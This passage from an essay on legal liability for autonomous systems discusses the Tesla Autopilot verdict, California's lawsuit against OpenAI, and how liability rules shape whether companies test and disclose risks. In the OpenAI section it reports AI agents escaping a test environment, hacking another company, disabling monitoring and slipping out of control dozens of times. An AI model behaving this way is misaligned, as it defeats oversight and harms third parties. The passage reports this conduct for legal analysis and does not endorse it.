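- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The first would have enforced an operational design domain, and the other two would have acted as runtime monitors. So part of the plaintiffs' case was that Tesla had told drivers about limits it should have built into the car.

The groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, and that under Florida law a product is judged by the knowledge of its time. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. More automatic braking could cause collisions by stopping cars for hazards that aren't there. The groups also argue that punishing a company for not adding more safety features to the ones it had will discourage others from adding any. This argument has some force, but a system that does much of the steering isn't just an extra safety feature, because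 drivers who trust it may watch the road less. The brief also cites an article on why warning labels may be pointless, which does little to support a company that relied on warnings.

The verdict shows that extensive warnings don't guarantee protection from liability to bystanders, who had no chance to read them. It doesn't show how American courts will treat acknowledged unpredictability in general, because a distracted driver is a familiar danger and the jury considered both the design and the warnings.

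The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or else limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

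### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

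The state can argue that OpenAI knew its agents might do something harmful and failed to contain them. It doesn't need to show that anyone foresaw an attack on this particular company. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers raised this before the attack, the admission supports a charge of recklessness more than one of negligence.

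California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks civil penalties and changes to the company's practices (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices at issue (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that it has responded openly, by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The case is at an early stage, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

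The state uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. But it also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The state says the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had published.

### Does liability teach companies to keep quiet?

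*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards they knew or could have known about. In one case, oil companies' internal documents acknowledging the risk of contamination established that the contamination was foreseeable. A company that fears this might stop publishing its doubts and, worse, stop investigating them.

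The strength of the temptation not to test depends on the liability rule. Suppose a product has a one in five chance of having a fault that would cause £10 million of harm. A test that costs £500,000 would reveal the fault, and a repair would cost another £500,000. If the company pays only for faults it knew about, it can avoid all costs by not testing. If it pays for any fault, not testing costs it £2 million on average, while testing and repairing any fault found costs £600,000 on average. Liability that doesn't depend on knowledge therefore gives the company a financial reason to test.

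The EU directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that one was likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can still try to rebut either presumption.

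Punitive damages are a harder problem because they usually depend largely on what the company knew. Courts could give a company credit if it acted on a doubt it had recorded, for example by restricting a product until it had done more testing. They could go further and refuse to admit such records as evidence. American federal courts already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence or a defect, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. But extending this rule to doubts recorded before release would go too far, because those records may be the victim's only proof that the company was reckless.

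The European Union allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims whom nobody has to compensate. An industry levy could therefore pay for injuries from defects that nobody could have discovered, so that victims don't bear the cost of the Article 11 defence.

Another model is American aviation, where pilots who report their unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. A similar rule could protect AI developers from fines for near misses they report promptly, while leaving injured people free to claim compensation.
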